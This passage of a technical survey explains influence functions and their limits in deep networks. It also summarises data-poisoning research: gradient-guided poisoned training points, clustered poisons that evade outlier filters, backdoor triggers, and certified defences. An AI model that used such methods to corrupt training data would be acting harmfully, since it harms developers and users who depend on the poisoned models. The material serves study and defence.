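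These results show how sensitive a model can be, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Saving the altered images in an ordinary 8-bit format would remove the changes. The top layer also had slightly more input features (2,048) than training images, which leaves many directions in which few images vary. According to Koh and Liang, the attack exploits these directions, and they expected it to be harder with more training data.

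### Differentiating through the training steps

The implicit derivative assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, which is rarely true of a neural network. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, instead differentiated the steps of training themselves. Gradient descent with step size η replaces θ by θ − η∇R(θ). Differentiating one step with respect to the training input x gives

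dθₜ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₜ) · dθₜ/dx − η∇ₓ∇L(z, θₜ)/n

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. If training converges to a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, this recursion converges to the implicit derivative, −H⁻¹∇ₓ∇L/n. If training stops early, the recursion gives the derivative of the parameters actually reached. On the four-point line with η = 0.01, the derivative with respect to a response reaches 54 per cent of its final value after 10 steps and 98 per cent after 50.

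The calculation runs backwards from the end of training. To avoid storing the parameters from every step, Muñoz-González and colleagues recovered them by reversing the updates. Later researchers also used derivatives through the training run for attribution.

The first attacks were on small models for detecting spam and ransomware, each trained on 100 examples. When the attacker controlled about 15 per cent of the spam training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30 per cent for two linear models and 25 per cent for a small neural network. For a logistic regression trained on 1,000 images to recognise the ten digits, poisoning less than 6 per cent of the data almost doubled the error rate. Another attack aimed to make the model classify 8s as 3s. Poisoning less than 4 per cent of the data raised the error rate on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent.

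They then poisoned a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, training all of them. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 raised its error rate only slightly, and the increase was not significant. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2 to 4.3 per cent. Images designed to poison the logistic regression had no effect on the network. The test was small, with three digits and five random splits of the data, but it was the first sign that these attacks might not succeed against whole networks.

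### Getting past data filters

A common defence is data sanitization, which discards unusual training points before fitting. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested it on linear classifiers. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and could add up to 3 per cent of poisoned points. The defender removed the most unusual 5 per cent of each class according to one of five measures:

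- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from that centre along the line between the two class centres
- loss under a model fitted to all the data
- distance from the main directions of variation in the data
- distance to the fifth nearest neighbour.

None of the earlier attacks tested got past these data filters. The new attacks added poisoned examples equal to 3 per cent of the training data, or about 124 emails for a spam classifier. They raised that classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent.

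The attacks worked partly because the poisoned points were close together. A point with five near-copies has close neighbours, however far it is from the rest of the data. A cluster also influences the model's fit more than a single point does, which lowers the loss of each member. The attacker deliberately creates the masking that Welsch and Kuh found by accident in their savings data.

Clustering the poisoned points does not necessarily weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, if an attacker can produce certain parameters with some number of poisoned points, they can also produce them with at most that many copies of two distinct points, one per class. The theorem allows fractional copies and assumes a fixed filter that accepts a convex region for each class.

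To evade filters based on class centres, which a few points can hardly move, they limited the search to points the filters would accept. One of their three methods used influence functions to approximate the gradient. Another first found "decoy" parameters with a high test error but a low training loss, then looked for points that would lead the learner to those parameters. These poisoned points can have a low loss in the final model, so discarding points with a high loss may miss them.

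### Training a whole network from scratch

The strongest results so far involved linear models or a single trained layer. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared six later attacks on image classifiers under the same conditions, but did not include the influence-function attack. Four of the six were designed to make the classifier misclassify one chosen image. The other two were backdoor attacks, which cause errors on images that contain a trigger, here a small patch.

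In every test, the attacker could alter 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, each by a small amount. The first two columns of results are for training only the top layer, on 2,500 images. The attacker knows the frozen network in the first column but has to design the attack on a different one in the second.

| Attack | Top layer, known network | Top layer, unknown network | Whole network from scratch |
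|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The fall from the first column to the last exaggerates the effect of training from scratch, because the last column averages over three kinds of network and the attacker had access to only one of them. Success rates still fell from between 6.5 and 9.5 per cent in the middle column to below 3 per cent in the last. The exception was Witches' Brew, which matches gradients and succeeded in about a quarter of trials.

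On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, Witches' Brew succeeded in 32 per cent of trials and bullseye polytope in 44 per cent when the network was trained from scratch, while the other attacks succeeded in at most 4 per cent. Each attack had only 25 trials, so the two higher rates have standard errors of nearly 10 percentage points.

The derivative suggests several reasons why poisoning is harder when the whole network is trained. When most layers are frozen, the attacker knows exactly which features an altered image will have. When the whole network is trained, those features change during training and depend on the random start. The loss also has many minima, and the implicit derivative describes only how the current minimum moves. A flexible network may also be able to fit a few poisoned images without changing its other predictions much.

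An attack's success also depends on ordinary details of training. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the feature collision attack in a setting close to the original, it succeeded in 92 per cent of trials. This fell to 51 per cent when they used a standard optimizer with random crops and flips of the training images. In another test, they mirrored the target image, and the attack succeeded in only 7 per cent of trials. These results come from small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026.

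### Measuring exposure

Koh and Liang suggested that developers could also use the size of the gradient that guides an attack to measure how vulnerable a model is to changes in its training data. In the four-point example, the prediction at x = 5 is most sensitive to errors in the x-value of (3, 3) and in the response of (4, 8).

Because the measure is a derivative, it describes only small changes to one point, for a particular test point. The worst position for (3, 3) was far from where the gradient led. The measure can also be too small when the attacker adds points, as the influence estimates were for Rubinstein and Hopkins's mislabelled car.

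Hampel's gross-error sensitivity is a broader measure because it covers every possible position of a bad point. It is infinite for a linear SVM with unbounded inputs, and Biggio and colleagues had to confine their attack point to a bounded region because their validation loss could otherwise grow without limit.

### Limiting the damage

Christmann and Steinwart's bound for kernel methods grows in proportion to the share of bad data. In the example with λ = 0.05, the bound was 0.04 for one bad point among 1,000. If the attacker controls 3 per cent of the data, it rises to 1.2, which is enough to flip a prediction at the margin of 1. A guarantee against one bad point can therefore give no protection against a coordinated group.

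Raising λ tightens the bound, but Koh and colleagues found that it could also make a model more susceptible to attack, because a more strongly penalized model was less able to fit the small share of poisoned points. Unlike a flexible model, it may be unable to fit those points separately and have to shift its predictions for the clean data as well.

Limiting the gradients during training has a similar problem. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists gradient limiting as an existing defence, along with data augmentation and adding random noise. It resembles clipping the score in robust statistics and, like bounded-influence regression, is weak against many bad points. A loss with an upper limit, such as Tukey's bisquare, restricts influence further, but it offers less protection against poisoned points that the final model fits well.

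A certified defence has a proven limit on the damage from any attack of a given kind and size. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang looked for such limits for classifiers that remove outliers before fitting. Levine and Feizi (2020) instead used a vote among many models, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) develops this approach further.

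In the simplest version, the developer divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so a poisoned point can affect only one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "fish". Changing 19 votes leaves "fish" ahead by 51 to 49, so no attack with 19 or fewer poisoned points can alter the result. This argument uses no derivatives and doesn't assume a convex loss, so it also applies to deep networks trained from scratch. But each model learns from only 1 per cent of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. 19 points are also less than 0.04 per cent of a 50,000-image training set, far below the 3 per cent that Koh and colleagues allowed their attacker.

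## Which assumptions fail in deep networks

The influence formula assumes that the training loss is smooth and has a positive definite Hessian, and that training has reached its only minimum. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Models with one or two parameters can show how each assumption fails.

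### More than one minimum

The loss θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + 0.3θ has two minima, a shallow one at θ = 0.79 and a deeper one at θ = −1.13. Suppose training ended at 0.79, where the curvature is 0.86. If reweighting the data then adds a small multiple of θ to the loss, the influence function formula divides the added slope by 0.86 and predicts that θ falls by that amount.

| Term added to the loss | Predicted θ | θ after gradient descent from 0.79 |
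|---|---|---|
| 0.02θ | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.05θ | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.08θ | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.10θ | 0.67 | −1.16 |

The shallow minimum disappears once the added slope exceeds 0.085, and descent then continues to the other minimum. The formula uses only the gradient and Hessian at 0.79, which are the same for every row, so an analyst can't use it to determine how close this threshold is.

The derivative itself does not require a convex loss, because the implicit function theorem concerns only the loss near the fitted parameters. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves that an invertible Hessian is enough, even where the loss curves downward in some directions.

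A new training run may still end at a different minimum. Even on the original loss, a run that starts at θ = 0 ends at −1.13 instead of 0.79. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in networks, where a small change in the data can make training end at a different minimum that no local approximation can predict.

The usual fix is to ask only about changes near the fitted parameters. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cold-start retraining, which begins from the original initial parameters, from warm-start retraining, which begins from the fitted ones. The influence formula is much closer to warm-start retraining. Restricting the question this way keeps the derivative usable, but leaves open what model the developer would have obtained without the data point. The attribution method TRAK goes further and replaces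 the network with its linear approximation around the fitted parameters. With the usual losses, this makes the problem convex again, but the problem now concerns the approximation rather than the network itself.

### A Hessian without an inverse

Suppose the data are the two numbers 1 and 3, and we estimate their mean as a product uv under squared loss. Every pair with uv = 2 fits equally well, so the minima form a curve. At any of them, the Hessian is

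H = [v², uv; uv, u²]

where the semicolon separates the rows. It has curvature u² + v² in the direction (v, u), which changes the product, and none along the curve. With no curvature in one direction, H has no inverse.

Putting more weight on the observation 3 raises the best product uv, but it doesn't determine which pair (u, v) on the new curve training would reach. The influence on u and v is therefore undefined. The influence on the prediction uv is still defined, and we can calculate it with the pseudo-inverse, which inverts H in the directions with curvature and ignores the flat ones. For the observation 3, this influence is 3 − 2 = 1 whichever pair we start from, the same as Hampel's influence curve gives for the mean.

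Damping is the more common repair. Adding λ times the identity matrix makes H invertible, but it also adds curvature in the direction that matters. The influence on the prediction shrinks by the factor

(u² + v²) / (u² + v² + λ)

| Fitted pair | Prediction | Influence, pseudo-inverse | Influence, damping λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = v = √2 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| u = 4, v = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |

The two models learned the same prediction from the same data, but the damped formula gives different influences. A training run that starts at (1, 1) ends at the first pair, and one that starts at (4, 0) ends close to the second. Damped scores therefore depend partly on how a network represents its function, so comparing their sizes across networks is risky.

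In real networks, the loss is nearly flat in many directions. Schioppa and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which most eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures of the loss along separate directions, cluster near zero. Inverting such a matrix magnifies small errors. Li and colleagues found a related problem in the features of a ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. The largest variance among the features was more than 100,000 times the smallest, and the inverse of the feature covariance made their bound on changes in attribution scores about 10,000 times larger. They could not certify the order of any pair of training examples using ordinary distances between data points, but they could certify 68.7 per cent of the pairs when they measured distance relative to the feature covariance. These certificates cover a different set of changes to the data, because the new distance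 counts a change in a low-variance direction as large.

Schioppa and colleagues recommend approximating the pseudo-inverse. An algorithm called the Arnoldi iteration finds the directions with the largest curvatures in absolute value, and the influence calculation lets the parameters move only in those directions. They used 32 directions in their experiments. This avoids dividing by tiny curvatures and requires much less computation, but it discards any effect an example has through the remaining directions.

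### Training that stops before the minimum

The formula assumes that the gradient of the average loss is zero, but developers often stop training before that point to save computing time or avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang stopped training their convolutional network after 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 iterations lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

In an appendix, they worked out what happens if the average loss has gradient g at the stopping point. After adding weight ε to a training point z, one Newton step changes the parameters by approximately

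−H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

The first term is the descent that remains because training stopped before reaching a minimum, and it is the same whichever example z is deleted. The second term is the influence estimate. Retraining after a deletion therefore combines the remaining descent with the effect of the deletion, and the remaining descent can be much larger.

Suppose training for the four-point line stops at a slope of 1 instead of 1.5. The table compares the influence estimates at that slope with the results of deleting each point and training to the minimum.

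| Point deleted | Influence estimate at slope 1 | Change in slope after deletion and further training | Same, minus the 0.5 from finishing the descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.03 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| (2, 1) | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| (3, 3) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| (4, 8) | −0.53 | −0.07 | −0.57 |

Deleting (1, 2) should lower the slope slightly, but the slope rises by 0.48 because training continues. After we subtract the common 0.5, the estimates for (1, 2) and (4, 8) are reasonable. The point (3, 3) gets an influence of zero because it lies on the line with slope 1, although it has a clear effect on the final fit. Koh and Liang's approximation drops a term proportional to both ε and g, but their argument works only close to a minimum, and here the term is too large to ignore.

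### Negative curvature and the Gauss–Newton matrix

Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downward in some directions. If training of the product model stops at u = v = 0.5, the prediction is 0.25, and the curvature is −1.25 in the direction that raises u and v equally. Dividing by this negative curvature reverses the sign of the influence, so according to the formula, giving the observation 3 more weight would lower the prediction.

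Damping can make the error from negative curvature worse. If the curvature is −1.25, damping with λ = 1 raises it to −0.25, so the estimated influence still has the wrong sign and is five times as large. Only a λ above 1.25 corrects the sign. In the ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularization was of order 0.0001.

The conjugate gradient method assumes a positive definite matrix, and when Schioppa and colleagues used it, the resulting scores had no predictive power. They switched to the conjugate residual method, which doesn't need this assumption, and recommend it for networks. Some reported failures of influence functions may therefore come from the choice of solver. But a better solver doesn't remove the negative curvature, and even an exact solution would have the wrong sign in the product model.

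The more common repair replaces the Hessian with a matrix that can't have negative curvature. By the chain rule, the Hessian of one example's loss has two parts:

∇²L = JᵀBJ + (slope of the loss in the outputs) × (second derivatives of the outputs)

J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and B is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is the average of the first part, JᵀBJ, over the training data. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, are convex in the outputs, so neither B nor JᵀBJ has negative curvature. All negative curvature comes from the second part, which G omits. G can still have flat directions, so researchers add damping and use G + λI.

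At u = v = 0.5, the choices give these influences for the observation 3.

| Matrix | Curvature when u and v rise together | Influence on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | −1.25 | −1.10 |
| Hessian, λ = 1 | −0.25 | −5.50 |
| Hessian, λ = 2 | 0.75 | 1.83 |
| Gauss–Newton | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Gauss–Newton, λ = 1 | 1.50 | 0.92 |

The Gauss–Newton matrix always gives the correct sign here, but the size of the influence still depends heavily on λ, which the analyst must choose. As λ grows, (G + λI)⁻¹ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so ranking by influence becomes the same as ranking by the inner product of the training and test gradients.

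### Kinked activations

The rectified linear unit has no derivative at zero, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. The Gauss–Newton matrix uses only first derivatives of the network, so it is defined unless a unit's input is exactly zero. But derivatives at the fitted parameters do not account for units that would switch on or off during retraining.

If we fit a single unit that predicts max(0, θ − x) to the points (0, 2), (0, 0) and (1.2, 0) by squared error, the best θ is 1. At this θ the unit outputs zero for the third point, which therefore adds neither gradient nor curvature. If we delete (0, 0), the influence formula predicts that θ rises to 1.5, and a Newton step predicts 2. The actual value is 1.6, because once θ passes 1.2 the unit's output for the third point is positive, and the error there grows with θ. The Newton step, which was exact for the four-point line, has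 the larger error here.

Koh and Liang suggest smoothing the kinks when calculating influence, as they did for the hinge loss. This would give the third point some curvature before the unit switches on, but the amount of smoothing is another setting to choose.

### Five sources of disagreement with retraining

Bae and colleagues measured how much each of these problems contributes to the difference between influence estimates and retraining. They started from a cold-start retraining without one example and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate.

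| Source of disagreement | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the fitted parameters |
| Proximity gap | A penalty of ½λ times the squared distance keeps the parameters close to the fitted ones |
| Non-convergence gap | A loss for which the fitted parameters are already optimal replaces the training loss |
| Linearization error | Linear and quadratic approximations replace the network and the loss |
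| Solver error | An iterative algorithm solves the linear system approximately |

The second step corresponds to damping, because adding λ to the curvature has the same effect on the derivative as adding this penalty to the loss. The first three steps change the quantity being estimated, so Bae and colleagues call the resulting differences "gaps" and use "error" only for those from the last two.

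They trained each model once on all the data, then 20 more times, leaving out a different random example each time. They measured each step by the average distance between the models' outputs on the training data. The models ranged from logistic regression to convolutional networks and a small two-layer transformer language model.

For logistic regression, all five differences were small. For the networks, the three gaps were much larger than the two errors, usually by a factor of at least ten. The language model had been trained for only ten epochs (passes through the data), and its largest gap came from non-convergence.

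In a small network trained on a tenth of MNIST, more training reduced the non-convergence gap, a wider network reduced the linearization error, and a stronger penalty on the parameters during training reduced the overall disagreement with retraining. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearization error. More damping reduced both the non-convergence gap and the linearization error but widened the proximity gap, so the formula approximated its target more accurately, but that target was further from the result of retraining.

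### What the damped formula computes

After the first three steps, what remains is a well-defined target that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped. With weight ε added to the point z, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

mean of Dᵢ(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θₛ‖² + εL(z, θ)

The term Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs for training example i. Write ℓᵢ for the example's loss as a function of the network's output, and a and aₛ for the outputs at θ and θₛ. Then, for a single output,

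Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(a) − ℓᵢ(aₛ) − ℓᵢ′(aₛ)(a − aₛ)

Dᵢ is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. It is zero at the old output, where the two meet, and it is never negative because a convex loss never lies below its tangent. For half the squared error, Dᵢ is ½(a − aₛ)², which is the loss for training on the network's own predictions instead of the original labels.

With ε = 0, θₛ minimizes the whole expression even if training stopped early, so no descent remains unfinished. The slope of Dᵢ with respect to the output is also zero at θₛ. This removes the part of the Hessian that can have negative curvature, and the Hessian of the first two terms is exactly G + λI. The implicit function theorem then gives

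dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ)

The damped Gauss–Newton formula is therefore the exact derivative of the PBRF, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also emphasizes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sketches a derivation using the same theorem.

Suppose we stop training the product model at u = v = 0.5, set λ = 1, and add a weight of 0.1 to the observation 3. The formula gives a rise of 0.092 in the model's prediction, and minimizing the PBRF objective gives a rise of 0.104. Continuing ordinary training on the reweighted data raises the prediction by 1.84, but finishing training without the added weight would raise it by 1.75.

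Bae and colleagues then compared the formula's predicted changes in test loss with the changes under each target. The table shows the correlations for networks trained on MNIST images.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
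| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions per network, a correlation below about 0.44 in absolute value could easily arise by chance, but the last two columns still differ clearly from the first two. The multilayer perceptron used rectified linear units, so the kinks in these units did not prevent close agreement with the PBRF when only one example changed. For LeNet, the rank correlation of 0.52 means the formula ordered many of the examples wrongly even when judged against the PBRF.

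Other researchers had called influence functions for networks fragile. Bae and colleagues replied that they accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. This is true of the calculation, but the formula is the derivative of the PBRF by construction, so a high correlation between the two mainly confirms that removing one example is a small enough change for a linear approximation. It can't show that the PBRF is useful to a developer. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can also identify influential or mislabelled examples, which is plausible because a search for wrong labels needs only a useful ranking. But a developer who has to know whether a model would still make a prediction without certain documents needs to know the effect of retraining, which the PBRF does not give.

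The PBRF does not require convexity, convergence or an invertible Hessian, and researchers can test faster algorithms against it. However, it no longer corresponds to a model trained without the data point. It also depends on the damping strength λ, so two analysts who use different values of λ are estimating different quantities.

Later work has widely adopted the PBRF. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss–Newton matrix for large language models and interprets the results through the PBRF. In *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) adapted it to networks that pass information along the connections of a graph. Deleting a connection changes both the fitted parameters and the path by which the network computes its predictions, so they added a term for the path, which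 earlier influence functions for such networks had left out.

### How long a prediction holds

Schioppa and colleagues looked for the limits of influence functions in the training process. They began with TracIn, which Pruthi and others published in 2020. In its simplest form, TracIn multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at several points during training and adds up the products. It requires no Hessian and accounts for the path training followed.

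Schioppa and colleagues showed that it misses part of that path. If ηₜ is the step size, gₜ the example's gradient and Hₜ the Hessian at step t, differentiating the training steps, as in the poisoning attacks on networks, gives

dθ_T/dε = −Σ ηₜgₜ − Σ ηₜHₜ · dθₜ/dε

TracIn keeps only the first sum. The second is there because a change at one step also alters the gradients at all later steps.

If training continues from the minimum of the four-point line with a step size of 0.01 and extra weight on (4, 8), TracIn's sum for the slope grows by 0.08 at every step and reaches 4 after 50 steps. The true derivative levels off near 1.07 because the positive curvature pulls the slope back. In a direction with a constant negative curvature of −1.25, the derivative would instead double about every 56 steps at the same step size.

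This growth is the assumption that Schioppa and colleagues could not repair. They proved that the distance between the parameters with and without the change is at most

CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

where S is the sum of the step sizes so far, C limits how much the change alters the gradients, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary. After any fixed number of steps the derivative still exists, but as it grows, the linear approximation holds only for smaller and smaller ε.

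The distance may grow more slowly than its upper bound. For the four-point line, the distance stops growing while the bound keeps increasing. They therefore measured the distance in BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They continued training with extra weight on 16 examples and kept the order of the data and all other random choices fixed. In both networks, the distance grew exponentially with S, first quickly and then more slowly.

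Schioppa and colleagues next tested the predictions themselves and found that influence scores predicted changes in loss only early in retraining, even when training was perfectly repeatable. They reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training and recorded the loss on 16 test examples after every step. They then subtracted the loss of an otherwise identical run without the change, which largely cancelled the effect of unfinished descent. For BERT, the scores correlated strongly with the changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly.

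They concluded that researchers should both test and use influence functions over a short period of further training. To correct a wrong prediction, for example, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, gave them the test example's correct label, and trained for at most 50 more steps. This worked much better for BERT than relabelling random examples that shared the wrongly predicted label, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average.

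This approach needs neither convexity nor a finished training run, and the developer can make the predicted change with little compute. However, it doesn't predict how a model trained from scratch would differ. The approach fits well with the PBRF. Bae and colleagues note that for quadratic losses, stopping after a few steps has a similar effect to penalizing the distance from the starting point, so a damped formula and a short period of further training describe similar changes.

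### Distributions over training runs

Both reinterpretations start from one fitted model, but the effect of removing an example depends heavily on the random choices made in training. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mlodozeniec and others on this more basic problem. If two runs on identical data differ by more than the example's effect, comparing one run with the example and one without it measures mostly noise. Mlodozeniec and others therefore treat the result of training as a distribution over runs and ask how changing the data shifts that distribution.

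Suppose runs on the loss with two minima start at random between −2 and 2 and follow the gradient downhill. About 41.5 per cent end at the minimum near 0.79 and the rest at the one near −1.13, so the average final θ is −0.33. Adding 0.05θ to the loss lowers this average by 0.082. The influence formula, applied at each minimum and averaged over the runs, predicts a fall of only 0.035. Most of the difference comes from the 2.2 per cent of runs that now end at the other minimum. The formula misses these switches because it uses only derivatives at a single minimum.

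When training is random, leave-one-out effects can be clearly defined over a distribution of training runs, without requiring a unique minimum. However, effects defined this way don't describe the particular model a developer has deployed, and checking an estimate directly takes many training runs with and without the example.

Bayesian influence functions also use a distribution, but over parameters instead of training runs. Bayesian statistics gives parameters θ a probability density proportional to e^(−nR(θ)), usually multiplied by a prior density, so parameters that fit the data well are more probable. If a training point z receives extra weight ε, the average of any quantity φ(θ) under this distribution changes at the rate

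−n × covariance of φ(θ) and L(z, θ)

This follows from differentiating the average and requires no Hessian. If the loss is quadratic and the distribution is narrow, the covariance matrix of the parameters is H⁻¹/n, and the result is the ordinary influence formula.

The covariance can exist even when H⁻¹ does not. For the loss θ⁴, the minimum has no derivative with respect to the weight, but the covariance gives a rate of 0.34√n for a point whose loss has slope −1. This rate is finite for every sample size n, although it grows without limit as n increases and the distribution narrows around the minimum.

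However, the analyst has to draw many parameter values from the distribution, and in a large network the samples may never move far from the starting point. Flat directions can also still cause problems. In the product model, the curve uv = 2 is infinitely long, so without a prior the density has an infinite integral and the average does not exist. A prior that keeps the parameters close to the fitted ones solves this, but the analyst must choose its strength, as with damping.

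## How well influence estimates predict the retraining of networks

The direct way to test an influence estimate is to remove a training point, retrain the model and compare the change in the loss on a test example with the predicted change. Researchers usually do this for dozens of training points and report the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. The two matched closely for the logistic regression model tested in 2017. For networks, the reported correlations range from almost 1 to below zero, and part of that variation comes from differences in how researchers ran the test.

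### What can distort the test

The most common measures are Pearson's correlation, which is highest when the predicted and actual changes lie on a straight line, and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only their order. Neither measures whether the predictions are the right size. For the four-point line and the test point (5, 6), Pearson's correlation is 0.84 and the rank correlation is exactly 1, but the predicted fall in test loss from removing (4, 8) is about ten times the actual fall.

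The correlation between estimated and true effects also depends on which training points the researcher removes. Suppose every estimate equals the true effect plus a random error with standard deviation 1. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is about 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.45, although the estimates are just as accurate. The correlation therefore tends to be high when the researcher removes only the points with the largest predicted effects, and low when the removed points have similar effects.

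Random variation in retraining lowers the correlation in the same way. If this variation is three times as large as the typical effect of a removal, even perfect estimates correlate at only 0.32 with the results of single runs. Averaging ten runs per removal would raise this to 0.73 but take ten times the compute.

Retraining from the trained weights (a warm start) avoids much of this variation and takes far less compute than starting from scratch, but it also favours the influence formula. Unfinished training doesn't affect the correlation if continued training lowers the test loss by the same amount after every removal.

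### The 2017 test of a small convolutional network

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which they trained on a tenth of MNIST. They kept it this small because they had to retrain it many times. Training had not converged and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. They then removed the 100 training images with the most influence on a misclassified test image, one at a time, and after each removal retrained from the trained weights for 30,000 steps, 6 per cent as many as in the original training. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

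This shows that the formula can work without a convex loss or a finished training run. A straight line through the predictions accounts for about 74 per cent of the variation in the actual changes. But the 100 images were under 2 per cent of the training data and were selected for their large predicted influence, so the test provides little evidence about the other images. Because the retraining was short, the test provides no evidence about what the network would have learned from scratch without one of the images. It is also weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger.

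### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result extended to other networks. They started with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because a network for it is small enough for the exact Hessian to be calculated. They retrained the network starting from its trained weights and judged the estimates by rank correlation, using the test flower with the highest loss.

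Weight decay, the usual name in deep learning for a penalty on the squared parameters, made influence estimates much better at predicting the results of retraining. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Basu and colleagues partly attributed the drop with depth to the largest curvature of the loss, which was higher in deeper networks. Stronger weight decay reduced this curvature, and in one deeper network it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. The random recursion for H⁻¹ was only slightly less accurate than the exact inverse, so the solver was not the main problem here.

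They then repeated the 2017 test with a similar small network. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 most influential images again agreed well with retraining for many test images, although the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. The agreement was much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of influence. Some of that drop is expected because the effects of these images span a narrower range, so it doesn't prove that the individual estimates were less accurate. But it does mean that the scores are a poor guide to how ordinary training examples rank by influence.

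The experiments on larger image classifiers removed the 40 most influential training images. The table gives rank correlations for two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
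| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With 40 removals, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily arise by chance, so the estimates for ResNet-50 on MNIST had no demonstrable value. Correlations tended to be lower for deeper networks and higher with weight decay, but the pattern was irregular. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without weight decay. Each entry comes from a single test image, and changing the image shifted some correlations by more than 0.2.

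The agreement mostly disappeared on harder data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rank correlation over several test images was 0.11. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, both kinds of correlation were below 0.15 for the two test images examined.

The ImageNet result reflects the test as much as the formula. Basu and colleagues retrained for two more epochs after each removal. When they trained for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect than this, so the retrained models were not a reliable check on the estimates. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead, but their preliminary group tests on ResNet-18 gave correlations of at most 0.21.

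### Objections to the fragility result

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the test itself might have caused much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of depth or width on the rank correlation. They attributed the earlier study's different result to its lack of repetitions and statistical tests.

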